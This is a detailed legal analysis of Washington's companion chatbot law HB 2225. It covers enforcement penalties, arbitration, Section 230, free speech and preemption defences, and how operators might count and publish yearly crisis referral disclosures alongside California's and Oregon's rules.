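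The number of violations should be lower for duties that require only "reasonable measures", since a bad message is evidence of a breach rather than a breach itself. On this view, if a chatbot tells 3,000 people it is human, that may be one violation, or perhaps one for each user left unprotected. The state would answer that Section 3 exists to protect people from those messages and that a single $7,500 penalty would deter nobody.

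An operator that does not publish its yearly disclosure has clearly committed at least one violation, but the total is similarly uncertain. The state might count two, since the Act requires the disclosure on the website and in any app. It could also argue that the violation continues each day, which would allow up to $2,737,500 for a full year on either the website or the app alone. The Act does not mention daily penalties, so an operator could reasonably object to that figure.

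Before filing a case, the state can use a civil investigative demand to get the numbers for these calculations from the logs, which show how many notices users missed. The operator then has to negotiate without knowing which count of violations a judge would accept. A settlement avoids that risk, but courts may then take years to decide what a violation is.

The state would normally estimate its enforcement work in a fiscal note, in which agencies predict what a bill will cost them. BillTrack50's *WA HB2225* (2026) lists a final fiscal note for the original House bill, which defined companion chatbots more narrowly than the Act does. An estimate based on that version could understate the number of companies the office now has to watch.

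Chatbot cases will also compete for funding with the office's other consumer protection work. Its consumer protection program, which covers every kind of business, spent about $53.1 million in the two-year budget period that ended in June 2025, according to the Washington Office of Financial Management's *100* (2025).

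## Defences: arbitration, federal law and free speech

An operator facing a private suit will usually try to move it to arbitration before arguing about what its chatbot did. If that fails, it can argue that a federal statute protects it, that the Act violates the Constitution, or that federal policy overrides state law. It will often be simpler to argue that the plaintiff has not proved an economic loss. The Attorney General does not have to prove one, so the federal and constitutional defences matter most in cases brought by the state.

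### Arbitration and class waivers

Many apps' terms of service require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator individually. Under Character.AI's terms, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Terms of Service*, disputes go to the arbitration company JAMS, and users waive jury trials and class actions. Users may still bring individual claims in small claims court.

The Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to enforce arbitration clauses unless they are invalid under general contract law, for example because they are grossly unfair. In *Scott v. Cingular Wireless* (2007), the Washington Supreme Court struck down a phone company's class waiver because it effectively shielded the company from small CPA claims. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar California rule in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), and a year later the Ninth Circuit held in *Coneff v. AT&T* that federal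 law overrides Washington's rule too. Courts will therefore normally enforce a class waiver in a valid arbitration clause. *Scott* can still help users whose terms waive class actions without requiring arbitration.

This could decide how much the hypothetical case of the 50,000 subscribers is worth. As a class, they might recover $600,000 or $6 million before trebling. In individual arbitration, each has a claim for $12 or $120, and most people would not bother to pursue it, even though an arbitrator can award attorney's fees under the CPA. Some plaintiffs' lawyers respond by filing thousands of arbitrations at once. The company usually pays most of the arbitration fees, which can exceed the claims themselves.

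A user can avoid the arbitration clause by showing that they never agreed to it. In *Wilson v. Huuuge* (2019), a man sued the maker of a casino app under Washington's gambling and consumer protection laws. The Ninth Circuit refused to order arbitration because the app never asked users to accept its terms, which were hard to find. A court reached the opposite result in a case involving the game platform Roblox. According to National Law Review, the sign-up screen clearly displayed links to the terms directly below the button, and the plaintiffs' long use and repeated purchases supported the finding that they had agreed.

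A court can also refuse to enforce an arbitration clause because its terms are unfair. In *Gandee v. LDL Freedom Enterprises* (2013), a CPA case against a debt adjustment company, the Washington Supreme Court refused to enforce a clause that required arbitration in California, made the loser pay the winner's lawyers and gave customers only 30 days to bring a claim. An operator that copies terms like these risks losing the whole clause. It can also waive its right to arbitrate by litigating first, even if the delay doesn't harm the other side, as the US Supreme Court held in *Morgan v. Sundance* (2022).

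### When the user is a minor

Under RCW 26.28.030, a contract binds a minor unless they disaffirm (disown) it within a reasonable time after turning 18 and return anything they received under it that they still control. A user of a free chatbot has little or nothing to return.

A minor loses this right under RCW 26.28.040 if they lied about their age and gave the company good reason to believe they were an adult. Many fourteen-year-olds will have entered a false birth year. But a plaintiff who relies on Section 4 of the Act often has to prove that the operator knew the user was a minor, and an operator that knew had no good reason to believe the false birth year. The same evidence could therefore both defeat the arbitration clause and establish that Section 4 applies. This reasoning does not apply if the plaintiff relies only on the chatbot being "directed to minors", because the operator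 may then have believed the false birth year.

The wording of the disaffirmance matters too. Arbitration clauses often include a delegation provision, which lets the arbitrator decide whether the dispute belongs in arbitration. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* (2025) describes a case in which a minor's letter disaffirmed "all contracts". The court treated this as a challenge to the terms as a whole, not to the delegation provision, so it declined to decide whether the arbitration agreement was valid. A careful letter would disaffirm the delegation provision by name, then the arbitration clause, then everything else. Continuing to use the app can also undermine a disaffirmance. In the Roblox case, the court held that a girl had not effectively disaffirmed the terms while she kept playing.

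Families suing Character.AI in Texas spent months disputing whether they had to arbitrate. In March 2025, Google and Character.AI's founders argued that the parents had to arbitrate even though they had not signed the terms, according to MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025). MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025) reports the parents' reply that the clause was "buried" in the terms and could not bind children. An arbitrator eventually found that the clause did not cover one minor's claims, and the court let them resume that October, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025).

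Courts disagree about whether children must arbitrate when their parents accepted the terms. In May 2026, a federal court in California sent six children's privacy claims against the streaming company Roku to arbitration because their parents had agreed to it, as *Click, Agree, and Your Kids Are Bound* (2026) explains. But in *B.F. v. Amazon.com* (2021), the Ninth Circuit applied Washington law and refused to send children's claims over Alexa recordings to arbitration, because the children had not signed the agreement and their claims did not depend on it. That decision is not binding precedent, but it is the closer guide for HB 2225, since a CPA claim also rests on a statute rather than on the agreement. The father whose daughter charged $180 to his card has a similar argument if he never opened an account himself.

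These terms do not bind the Attorney General, who never agreed to them. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a federal agency could sue in court, and seek money for an individual worker, despite the worker's arbitration agreement. The same reasoning should let Washington seek refunds for subscribers who could not sue as a class. States already sue chatbot companies. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight coordinated but separate complaints that state attorneys general filed on October 14.

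### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider", and it overrides inconsistent state laws. So someone defamed in a Facebook post can generally sue the person who wrote it but not Facebook. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a company that helps write something can lose this protection.

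An operator's best argument is that its users help create what the chatbot produces. They write the prompts and, on many role-play apps, design the characters. Reason quotes the law professor Eric Goldman's suggestion that courts might treat a model and its user as "some kind of co-creators". It also quotes another commentator, Miers, who finds it hard to justify liability when a company has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them.

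The phrase "in part" is a strong counterargument because the operator's system, not the user who types the question, composes each sentence of the answer. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that Section 230 does not apply because OpenAI is the publisher of what ChatGPT produces. Miers's concern about users who defeat safeguards is reasonable, but HB 2225 already addresses much of it by requiring only "reasonable measures" to control what a chatbot says.

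The defence also fits some duties under the Act better than others.

| Claim | Operator's argument under Section 230 | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|
| The operator gave no notice that the chatbot is not human | The notice would sit beside content from users | Very weak, because the missing words are the operator's own |
| The chatbot said it was human | The user's prompts led to the answer | Weak, because the operator's system wrote the answer |
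| A character's fixed greeting, written by another user, said it was human | Another person wrote those words | Strongest, at least for the greeting itself |
| The operator had no self-harm protocol | Detecting suicidal messages means monitoring users' content | Weak, because the duty is to help the user who wrote them |
| The operator published no crisis referral count | The count depends on what users wrote | Very weak, because the operator compiles the count |

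No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's own output. National Law Review lists the question among those unresolved in the product liability suits against AI companies. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who used Character.AI, the company moved to dismiss under the First Amendment instead. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes that motion as the first of its kind in the chatbot suits.

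Two cases about fraudulent Facebook ads are more relevant. In *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), a federal court in California rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because Meta's generative AI had allegedly helped write the ads. In *Suddeth*, Meta won on Section 230 because the plaintiffs complained about how its algorithm spread the ads (Goldman 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). A companion chatbot writes much more than an ad tool does, so *Bouck* favours HB 2225 plaintiffs. But the ruling was an early one based on allegations, and the court later dismissed the case because federal securities law preempted it.

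Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) similarly distinguishes hosting content from generating it. It cites *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), which held that a website kept its protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts. That ruling helps an operator that uses AI to screen messages between people, but not one whose AI takes part in the conversation. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google for defamation over answers from its Bard chatbot. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Judge Adams relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the novel questions about AI for later.

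Even an operator with a plausible argument may be unable to end a case quickly. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from suit. Under Judge Nguyen's opinion in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a company that loses a Section 230 motion in federal court generally has to wait until the case ends to appeal. Meanwhile, the plaintiff can ask for the company's safety tests and chat logs. In an article collected in Masnick and Beadon's *Section 230 stories*, Mike Masnick argues that the ruling removes Section 230's main benefit, because the cost of litigation can force a website to give in even if it would have won. He says the ruling allows more than 3,000 social media lawsuits to move forward.

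That criticism has merit for websites that host other people's posts, and those websites can still get lawsuits dismissed early. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit over anti-Rohingya posts on Facebook because other people had written the posts, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Class Suit Against Meta Over Facebook Content* (2026). Most companion chatbot operators cannot argue that other people wrote the messages their users complain about.

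### Free speech and the notice that a chatbot is not human

The First Amendment limits a state's power to restrict speech and to make people or companies speak. It applies in private CPA suits as well as state ones, because a court would be using state law to punish speech. HB 2225's required notice, its limits on what chatbots may say to minors, and its yearly disclosure each raise separate First Amendment issues. A court could strike down one and leave the others. Section 8 of the Washington State Legislature's final text keeps the rest of the Act in force if any part is invalid.

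The notice is the easiest requirement to defend. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. The statement that a chatbot is software is plainly factual.

Operators will cite recent suits over warning labels on social media. A federal court blocked Colorado's label for young users in 2025, and the state appealed to the Tenth Circuit. NetChoice (2026), a trade group for internet companies, relied on that ruling when it challenged Minnesota's labels. Its complaint also uses *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a US Supreme Court decision about counsellors' conversations with young clients, to support the principle that the right to speak includes the right not to speak. Bilyk's *'No 1st Amend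 exception for CA'* (2026) reports a similar suit against California's labels, and Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports another in New York.

Those laws require companies to publish mental health warnings, and the companies dispute that their services cause the harm. The notice that a chatbot is not human states a fact nobody can seriously dispute. An operator might do better to argue that the hourly notice for minors is too burdensome, but one short sentence an hour does not seem like much.

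The rule against chatbots claiming to be human should also survive in most cases, because the First Amendment does not protect false statements that mislead customers about what they are buying. The rule is harder to defend when applied to role-play, because a character's line in a story deceives nobody. That gives a judge a constitutional reason to read an exception for fiction into Section 3.

### Free speech and minors

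The limits in Section 4 are more vulnerable because they depend on what the chatbot says. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to such rules, so the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court used that test to strike down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. It held that a state cannot generally restrict minors' access to speech just because it thinks the speech is bad for them.

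Washington's legislature seems to have anticipated this argument. In section 1 of the Act, it found that companion chatbots, "unlike social media platforms or video games", are uniquely capable of imitating empathy, affection or intimacy. Technology companies have won many of their free speech cases over social media and video games. A court does not have to accept the finding, so the state will need evidence that a chatbot's pleas affect a teenager differently from those of a video game character.

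The state could also argue that a chatbot's output is not protected speech. In *Garcia*, Character.AI argued that its users had a right to receive what its chatbots said. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that Judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025 to dismiss the case on that ground. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights but, according to National Law Review, was not prepared to hold that the output was protected speech. Akin Gump's title therefore overstates the ruling. Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers worked on the family's case, also overstated it by summarizing it as a decision that the outputs "are not protected speech".

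Google and Character.AI agreed to settle *Garcia* and other cases in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), so no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. Washington courts do not have to follow it. Operators will argue that people wrote the training data, chose the system's instructions and designed its personality, and that users have a right to hear the result. That argument may well succeed eventually, and the state should prepare a defence of Section 4 that assumes it will.

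That defence is stronger against some parts of Section 4 than others. States may keep sexual material from minors if it is obscene for them, and in 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for porn sites, as Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Sues Virginia Over Social-Media Age-Verification Law* (2025) notes. That supports the rule on sexually explicit content. An operator has a better chance of persuading a court to narrow "suggestive dialogue", because the phrase could include a romance scene of the kind found in school library books.

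Of the rules on manipulative techniques, the one on soliciting purchases is the safest because it regulates a commercial request, which the Constitution protects less than other speech. The rule on prompting users to return resembles limits on notifications that NetChoice has challenged in Arkansas, although Arkansas's law blocks all notifications during set hours, while Washington's covers only prompts to return for emotional support or companionship. The rule on "excessive praise" is probably the most vulnerable because it restricts friendly words, and a court may doubt that the state can decide how much praise a teenager should hear.

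Operators will find it harder to get all of Section 4 struck down than to defend a single conversation. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court required anyone challenging a whole law to show how it applies across its full range of uses. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit relied on that approach when it refused to block most of California's limits on "addictive" feeds for minors, though it blocked a rule about displaying likes.

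### Free speech and the yearly disclosure

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is the main threat to the yearly disclosure. California had required large social media companies to report twice a year how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and how often they acted on such posts. The Ninth Circuit held that these reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny, and found that X, formerly Twitter, was likely to win. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce those requirements. Also in 2024, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement that online services write reports on how they might harm children.

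An operator could argue that HB 2225 makes the same mistake. To describe its protocol, the operator has to reveal what it treats as a sign of suicidal thoughts or an eating disorder, and experts may disagree about that. The count of referrals could also make a careful operator look dangerous, because better detection may produce more of them.

The state has a good answer. The Ninth Circuit objected to California making companies give their opinions on politically contested categories of speech. HB 2225 requires an operator to describe a safety procedure that it must already have and to count the messages it sent. The operator does not have to state that its chatbot causes self-harm or say what counts as hateful, and the Act does not stop it from explaining why its number is high. The disclosure will probably survive if the court applies the *Zauderer* test, and the count is easier to defend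 than a detailed account of how the protocol works. Under strict scrutiny, the state would have to explain why it could not collect the figures itself, and it could lose.

### Vagueness

The Constitution's due process guarantee also forbids laws so vague that people cannot tell what they prohibit, or that leave officials free to enforce them however they like. Courts tolerate more vagueness in rules for businesses than in criminal laws, but they are stricter with laws that restrict speech. HB 2225 regulates businesses and also restricts speech.

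Operators will challenge the phrase "similar forms of inappropriate emotional dependence", at the end of the rule on isolation, as well as "excessive praise" and "suggestive dialogue". The Act does not specify when a fourteen-year-old's dependence on a chatbot becomes inappropriate, or whether any amount would be appropriate. The Reason Foundation's testimony called for testable requirements based on concrete product features, and this phrase falls well short of that standard.

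However, a law can be difficult to interpret and still be constitutional. The CPA's ban on "unfair" practices survived a vagueness challenge in *State v. Reader's Digest Association* (1972), partly because courts had given the term a settled meaning in federal trade law. "Excessive praise" has no such history, but it appears in a list of examples and applies only to praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". A defendant whose conduct is clearly covered usually cannot challenge a law on the ground that it might confuse someone else. If a chatbot tells a child that it will disappear unless she buys credits, the operator will struggle to argue that it could not have known this was prohibited. The vagueness defence is more useful in less clear cases, such as when a chatbot tells a sixteen-year-old that her essay is wonderful.

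### Federal preemption

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, but an operator needs a federal statute or valid regulation to use this defence, and a president's disagreement with the state law is not enough.

In November 2025, Faegre Drinker's *Potential Challenges to State AI Laws; Senate Hearing on AI* (2025) reported on a draft executive order that would have the Justice Department challenge state AI laws. President Trump signed the final version on December 11. The order created a task force to bring those challenges. It also required the Commerce Department to list state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law might preempt state rules. Both documents were due by March 11, 2026, according to *78 State Chatbot Bills. 58 Lawsuits* (Ho, 2026). Governor Ferguson did not sign HB 2225 until March 24, so a Commerce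 list completed on time could not have included it as an enacted law.

The order asked the commission to look at state laws that require AI systems to alter truthful outputs, on the theory that such laws force companies to deceive people. That theory hardly applies to HB 2225, which requires operators to tell users the truth about what they are talking to. In any case, a policy statement from the commission would not bind a court.

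In the order, the president asked advisers to propose a national AI law to Congress that would leave state child-safety protections alone. This exception does not expressly stop the task force from suing over a state child-safety law. It would also cover only part of HB 2225, since the three-hour notice, the self-harm protocol and the yearly disclosure apply to adults too. A future federal statute with the same exception might preserve Section 4 and displace some of the rest.

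By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law that displaces state companion chatbot rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Some members want AI companies to face more liability. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Durbin and Hawley, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let people harmed by chatbots sue their developers, according to Bloomberg Government. An operator sued in January 2027 will therefore have little basis for a preemption defence apart from Section 230.

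A company could argue instead that Washington is regulating interstate commerce, because it may have to redesign a chatbot it offers across the country. The US Supreme Court made this argument difficult in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California law on pork sales that affected farms in other states. HB 2225 applies equally to companies from Washington and elsewhere, and covers only chatbots made available to users in the state.

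### A suit to block the Act

Without waiting to be sued, an operator can ask a federal court to stop the Attorney General from enforcing the law, as NetChoice has done in its challenges to social media laws. As of early December 2026, no company, trade group or federal agency appears to have filed such a suit against HB 2225 or another state's companion chatbot law.

Anyone who wants a court order blocking HB 2225 before January 1 has little time to seek one. In late July 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, nearly three months after the governor signed it. The company asked for an emergency order three days before the law took effect. The judge refused, mainly because of the delay, and did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its free speech claim, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. A challenger to HB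 2225 that filed in December would have waited more than eight months after the signing. The Minnesota decision does not bind a court in Washington, but judges generally consider delay when someone asks for urgent relief.

An order against the Attorney General would also leave much of the risk in place. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), which concerned a Texas abortion law enforced by private suits, the US Supreme Court refused to let the challengers block state judges and clerks from handling those suits. Washington users could likewise bring CPA claims while a case against the Attorney General continued, and an operator would have to raise its constitutional defences again in each suit.

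## Preparing the yearly disclosure

The yearly disclosure under Section 5(3) must include a description of the operator's self-harm protocol and the number of crisis referral notifications the operator issued in the preceding calendar year. Describing the protocol is fairly easy, but counting the notifications is harder because the Act does not define "crisis referral notification". Good-faith counts from the same year of chats can differ a hundredfold.

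### Describing the protocol

The published description can follow the order of Section 5(2) in the Washington State Legislature's final text. It can explain how the operator detects signs of self-harm, what the user then sees, and how the operator limits what the chatbot says about self-harm.

The Act does not specify how much detail is enough. An operator has good reason not to publish the exact phrases its filter looks for, since some users would then avoid them, and Section 5(3) does not clearly require it to. But a disclosure that only promised to take safety seriously would omit the safeguards that the section names. A reader should be able to tell what kind of system checks the messages, whether it checks all of them, and what happens when it flags one.

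Many operators can start from a page they already have, because California's companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), has required operators to publish details of their protocols online since January 1, 2026. Several companies' pages are easy to find.

Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) covers its chatbot Pi and cites the California law. When Pi detects suicidal content, it acknowledges the user's distress and links to local crisis services through ThroughLine, a company that runs a helpline directory. It may also pause the conversation to give the user a break. The companion app CHAI has a much shorter protocol. According to CHAI's *Safety Center*, the app scans every user message in real time, refuses to answer or substitutes a safer reply when it finds self-harm content, and refers users to crisis services if they express an intent to harm themselves.

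Anthropic has published a fuller protocol for its assistant Claude. *Protecting well-being of users* describes a classifier, a small AI model that scans active conversations in the consumer app for signs of suicidal thoughts. When it detects them, the app shows a banner that directs users to services such as 988, the national suicide hotline. According to the protocol, the banner can also appear when a user is writing fiction about suicide or asking how to help somebody else, so a count of banners may include users who are not having suicidal thoughts themselves.

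None of these three protocols gives a number of referrals, which California does not yet require, or mentions eating disorders, which a Washington protocol must cover. An operator that reuses its California page in Washington will need to add both. It should also check that the page covers both encouragement of self-harm and instructions for it, as Washington's rule does.

### Where to post it

The disclosure has to be on the operator's "website or websites", so a company with separate sites for two chatbots should post it on both. It also has to be "within" every mobile or web app where people can use the chatbot. A link in the settings menu that opens an outside web page might not meet that requirement, so showing the text in the app itself is safer. If the app loads the text from the company's server, the company can change the number each January without releasing a new version.

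The wording seems to cover a chatbot that runs inside another company's messaging app, because users reach it through that app, but the chatbot's operator cannot add a page to the app's menus. The operator could instead put the protocol and the number in the chatbot's profile, or have the chatbot send them when a conversation begins.

The Act also leaves open whether an operator with several chatbots should publish one total or a number for each. Publishing both satisfies either reading.

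The protocol description has to stay accurate between one January and the next. If an operator replaces its detection system in May, a page describing the old system no longer discloses the protocol the operator uses. Dating the page and keeping old versions will help the operator show what it had posted at a given time.

### How the clause changed

The Washington State Legislature's original bill required operators to publish the protocol and the yearly count on their websites. The first House substitute, from January, would have required them to post the protocol also in their apps, but to report the count each year to the Attorney General's office instead. The final Act requires operators to post the protocol and the count on their websites and in their apps.

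An operator relying on an old summary of the January version might send its number to the Attorney General and leave it off its website, which would violate the Act. All three texts list transparency in suicide prevention among their purposes. The final version fits that purpose better, because a report to the Attorney General would not by itself have informed the public.

Oregon's bill also changed. An early draft would have required operators to report to the Oregon Health Authority, but a legislative amendment replaced this with a report on a public website. The law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Oregon SB 1546*, still describes annual reporting to the health authority, even though it cites the final bill.

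### Whether Washington has a reporting duty

Washington operators must do the count, although some comparisons of state laws suggest that Washington requires less than its neighbours. In a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, Gluck concludes that California and Oregon "go further" by requiring formal reporting, and that Washington has no comparable requirement. The same chart quotes the Washington clause that requires the count.

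Gluck's distinction between the Oregon and Washington laws is about form. Under Oregon's law, operators must post a "report" by a fixed date, while Washington's clause does not use that word.

Unlike California, Washington has no state office that receives the numbers. Its law is much closer to Oregon's. Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires operators to publish the same two things as Washington on a public website, but does not require them to include the information in their apps. Oregon's fixed deadline makes a late report easier to identify, but a Washington user is more likely to come across the information.

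### Choosing what to count

Suppose a company's chatbots sent 3,000 messages in 2027 that referred users to crisis help, across 1,800 conversations with 1,200 users. In 2,000 of the messages, the app showed a banner with a hotline number. In the other 1,000, only the chatbot's own words named a hotline. For simplicity, assume that Washington accounts for one-fortieth of each of these counts.

| What the company counts | All users | Washington users only |
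|---|---|---|
| Every message with a referral | 3,000 | 75 |
| Only messages with a banner | 2,000 | 50 |
| Conversations with at least one referral | 1,800 | 45 |
| Users who received at least one referral | 1,200 | 30 |

The company could publish 3,000 or 30 without inventing anything. Some of these totals fit the Act much better than others.

#### Repeated messages

The Act requires operators to report the number of notifications they issued, not the number of people who received them. If a user writes about suicide three times in one evening and the app shows a banner each time, the ordinary reading is that it issued three notifications. California and Oregon both require operators to report the "number of times" they made a referral, which supports this reading.

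Counting conversations or users instead of notifications would keep repeated banners from inflating the total. An app that shows a banner after every message could report sixty for one user in one night. This is a good reason to publish the number of users as well, but a weak reason to leave out notifications the app issued.

The company also needs a rule for counting referral banners that stay on the screen. If one banner remains visible through ten messages, or appears again because the user reloads the page, the company has issued one referral. The company can avoid double counting by logging each referral when the system triggers it.

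#### Hotline text written by the chatbot

Some crisis referrals appear only in the chatbot's reply, without a banner. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that ChatGPT directs people in the United States to 988 when they express suicidal intent, and that this is "built into model behavior". A company that made all its referrals this way but counted only banners would report zero referrals.

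The better reading of Section 5(3) is that any response referring a user to crisis help counts, whether it comes from a banner, the chatbot or an employee. An operator could defend counting only banners because Section 5(2) requires "responses" that refer users to crisis resources, while Section 5(3) counts "notifications", and courts often presume that different words have different meanings. But the Act also uses different words for the same thing. Section 3 first requires a "disclosure" that the chatbot is not human, then calls it a "notification" in the next subsection.

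Chatbot-written referrals are harder to find in the records. Searching for "988" will catch most of them, but it will also catch replies that aren't referrals, such as an answer about when the hotline opened, and miss referrals that name only another service. A company can have people check a sample of the results and correct its search before the year ends. General advice to talk to a friend or find a therapist probably should not count as a referral, because Section 5(2) is about crisis resources such as hotlines. If one reply contains both a banner and a hotline number, counting it once is more natural.

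#### Fiction, and messages the system missed

Some users who see Anthropic's banners are engaging with fiction or helping a friend, and may be in no danger themselves. The total should still include them, because they received a crisis referral notification and Section 5(3) has no exception for them. A company that thinks including them makes its number misleading can also report them on a separate line.

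In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, Hanson concludes that operators will struggle to produce accurate reports because their systems miss indirect statements of suicidal thoughts. In a test Hanson describes, a user mentioned wondering about death lately, without any plan. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

Washington's bill required operators to report crisis referrals from the start, not the number of users who had suicidal thoughts. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of California's SB 243 would have made operators report how often suicidal ideation came up, whether the user expressed it or the chatbot prompted it. A later California Legislature analysis describes a count of referrals instead. When a system misses a message that should trigger a referral, it sends no notification,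 so an operator can publish an accurate count even if its system is poor.

#### Washington users or all users

The Act defines an operator by whether it serves "users in this state", but its definition of "user" is not limited to people in Washington. Read literally, the Act requires operators to count notifications issued to users everywhere.

An operator could reply that Section 1 refers to chatbots "in Washington state", so the legislature probably did not want a count that included conversations elsewhere. A Washington total would also be more useful to people in Washington. But to produce one, the operator would have to work out where each user was and attach that location to a record about the user's mental health. Locations inferred from internet addresses can also be wrong, especially for people who use a VPN.

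The literal reading seems slightly stronger and is easier to follow. A company that already knows which states its users are in can publish both totals. Either way, the company should leave out tests by its own staff, who are not "users" under the Act.

#### Stating the method

A few sentences can explain all of these choices. For the invented company, they might read:

> In 2027 our chatbots issued 3,000 crisis referral notifications to 1,200 users in 1,800 conversations. We counted every message that directed a user to a crisis service, whether in a banner (2,000) or in the chatbot's own words (1,000). The total covers users in all locations and includes conversations about fiction or about helping someone else. About 75 of the notifications went to users in Washington.

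The Act does not expressly require a company to explain how it counts, but the company should do so. Without an explanation, readers cannot tell whether 3,000 means 3,000 people or compare the number with another company's. The company should also use the same method each year. If the method changes, it should publish the previous year's number under both methods so that readers don't mistake a change in method for a change in how often users needed help.

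### Whether a 2026 number is due on January 1

The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, when the preceding calendar year is 2026. It has no transition period for Section 5(3), so on its face it requires operators to disclose a number for 2026 that day.

Operators can reasonably object that Washington did not require them to have a protocol, issue referrals or count them in 2026, and that new laws are presumed to apply only to future conduct. But the duty is to publish a disclosure in 2027, and including facts from an earlier year does not make what operators did that year illegal. The legislature could also have delayed the first disclosure, as California did when it put its law into effect in January 2026 and set the first reports for July 2027, but it chose a single date for everything.

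The literal reading is probably correct, and following it should take little extra work for operators that also serve California, because their first California report will need a 2026 count too. Other operators urgently need to stop deleting the records in December 2026. An operator whose logs go back only to September can publish the number for those months and explain the gap. One with no records at all should say so rather than publish a zero, which readers would take to mean that it made no referrals. Admitting the gap may not fully satisfy Section 5(3), but a court seems unlikely to be harsh about missing records that Washington had not required anyone to keep.

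A chatbot that launches in June 2027 has a true count of zero for 2026, and the page should explain that the service did not exist yet.

The same timing problem returns every year. The year that the disclosure must cover changes at midnight on December 31, before anyone can count that evening's referrals, and the Act provides no grace period. An operator could post a total on January 1, label it provisional, and correct it within a few days.

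### What California and Oregon require

| | Washington | California | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the count goes | Website and every app | Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts the data online | Public website |
| When | No set date; the duty begins January 1, 2027 | Yearly, beginning July 1, 2027 | By December 31 each year |
| Which referrals count | Crisis referral notifications issued to users | Notifications under the state's protocol rule | Referrals under the state's protocol rule |
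| Where the protocol goes | Website and every app | Website, and the report | Website, and the report |
| Personal information | No specific rule | Not allowed | Not allowed |

California amended its chatbot law in September 2026 but kept the yearly report requirement. The new statute, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", changes only the section of SB 243 with the protocol and the rules for minors. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) keeps the protocol and the duty to publish it, and does not change the separate section on yearly reports. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill also lists the report as existing law.

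Adam's Law does replace the short list of protections for users an operator knows are minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). From July 1, 2027, operators that allow children must also publish a child safety policy that includes a description of their crisis protocol for children. These operators will have two public descriptions of how they respond to suicidal users, plus their Washington page, and should make sure all three agree.

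A second California bill, SB 300, was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee in July 2026. According to LegiScan's *CA SB300*, it would amend the same section as Adam's Law, so it would not change the yearly report either.

The California Department of Public Health's *State Highlights Mental Health Resources for California Youth* (2025) says that the department will review the data for policy recommendations and track how often chatbots give suicide prevention guidance. Because the state will post the data, anyone will be able to compare a company's California number with the one on its Washington page. The two may differ for innocent reasons. The Washington page is a better place to explain them than California's report, which may contain only the items the law lists.

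### One log for three states

An operator can meet all three duties from a single log if it records enough about each referral when it happens. For every one, the log needs:

- the date and time, and which chatbot was involved
- a code for the user and for the conversation, in place of names
- the form of the referral: a banner, the chatbot's own words, or a message from staff
- the service it named, and whether it included a link
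- the reason, such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm, an eating disorder, fiction, or concern for someone else
- the user's state, if the company already knows it

The reason for a referral matters because California and Oregon tie their counts to their own protocol rules, which call for a referral when the user expresses suicidal or self-harm thoughts. If 600 of the invented company's 3,000 referrals concerned fiction or a friend, a narrow reading would exclude them, and the California total would be 2,400.

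Oregon's count could be lower still. A referral under its law must include contact information and a hyperlink for 988, or for a youth line if the company identifies the user as under 25. If 500 of the remaining 2,400 messages gave a phone number without a link, only 1,900 would qualify. The company could argue about whether to report the other 500, but the more serious problem is that each of those replies may have broken Oregon's law, so it would do better to add the link.

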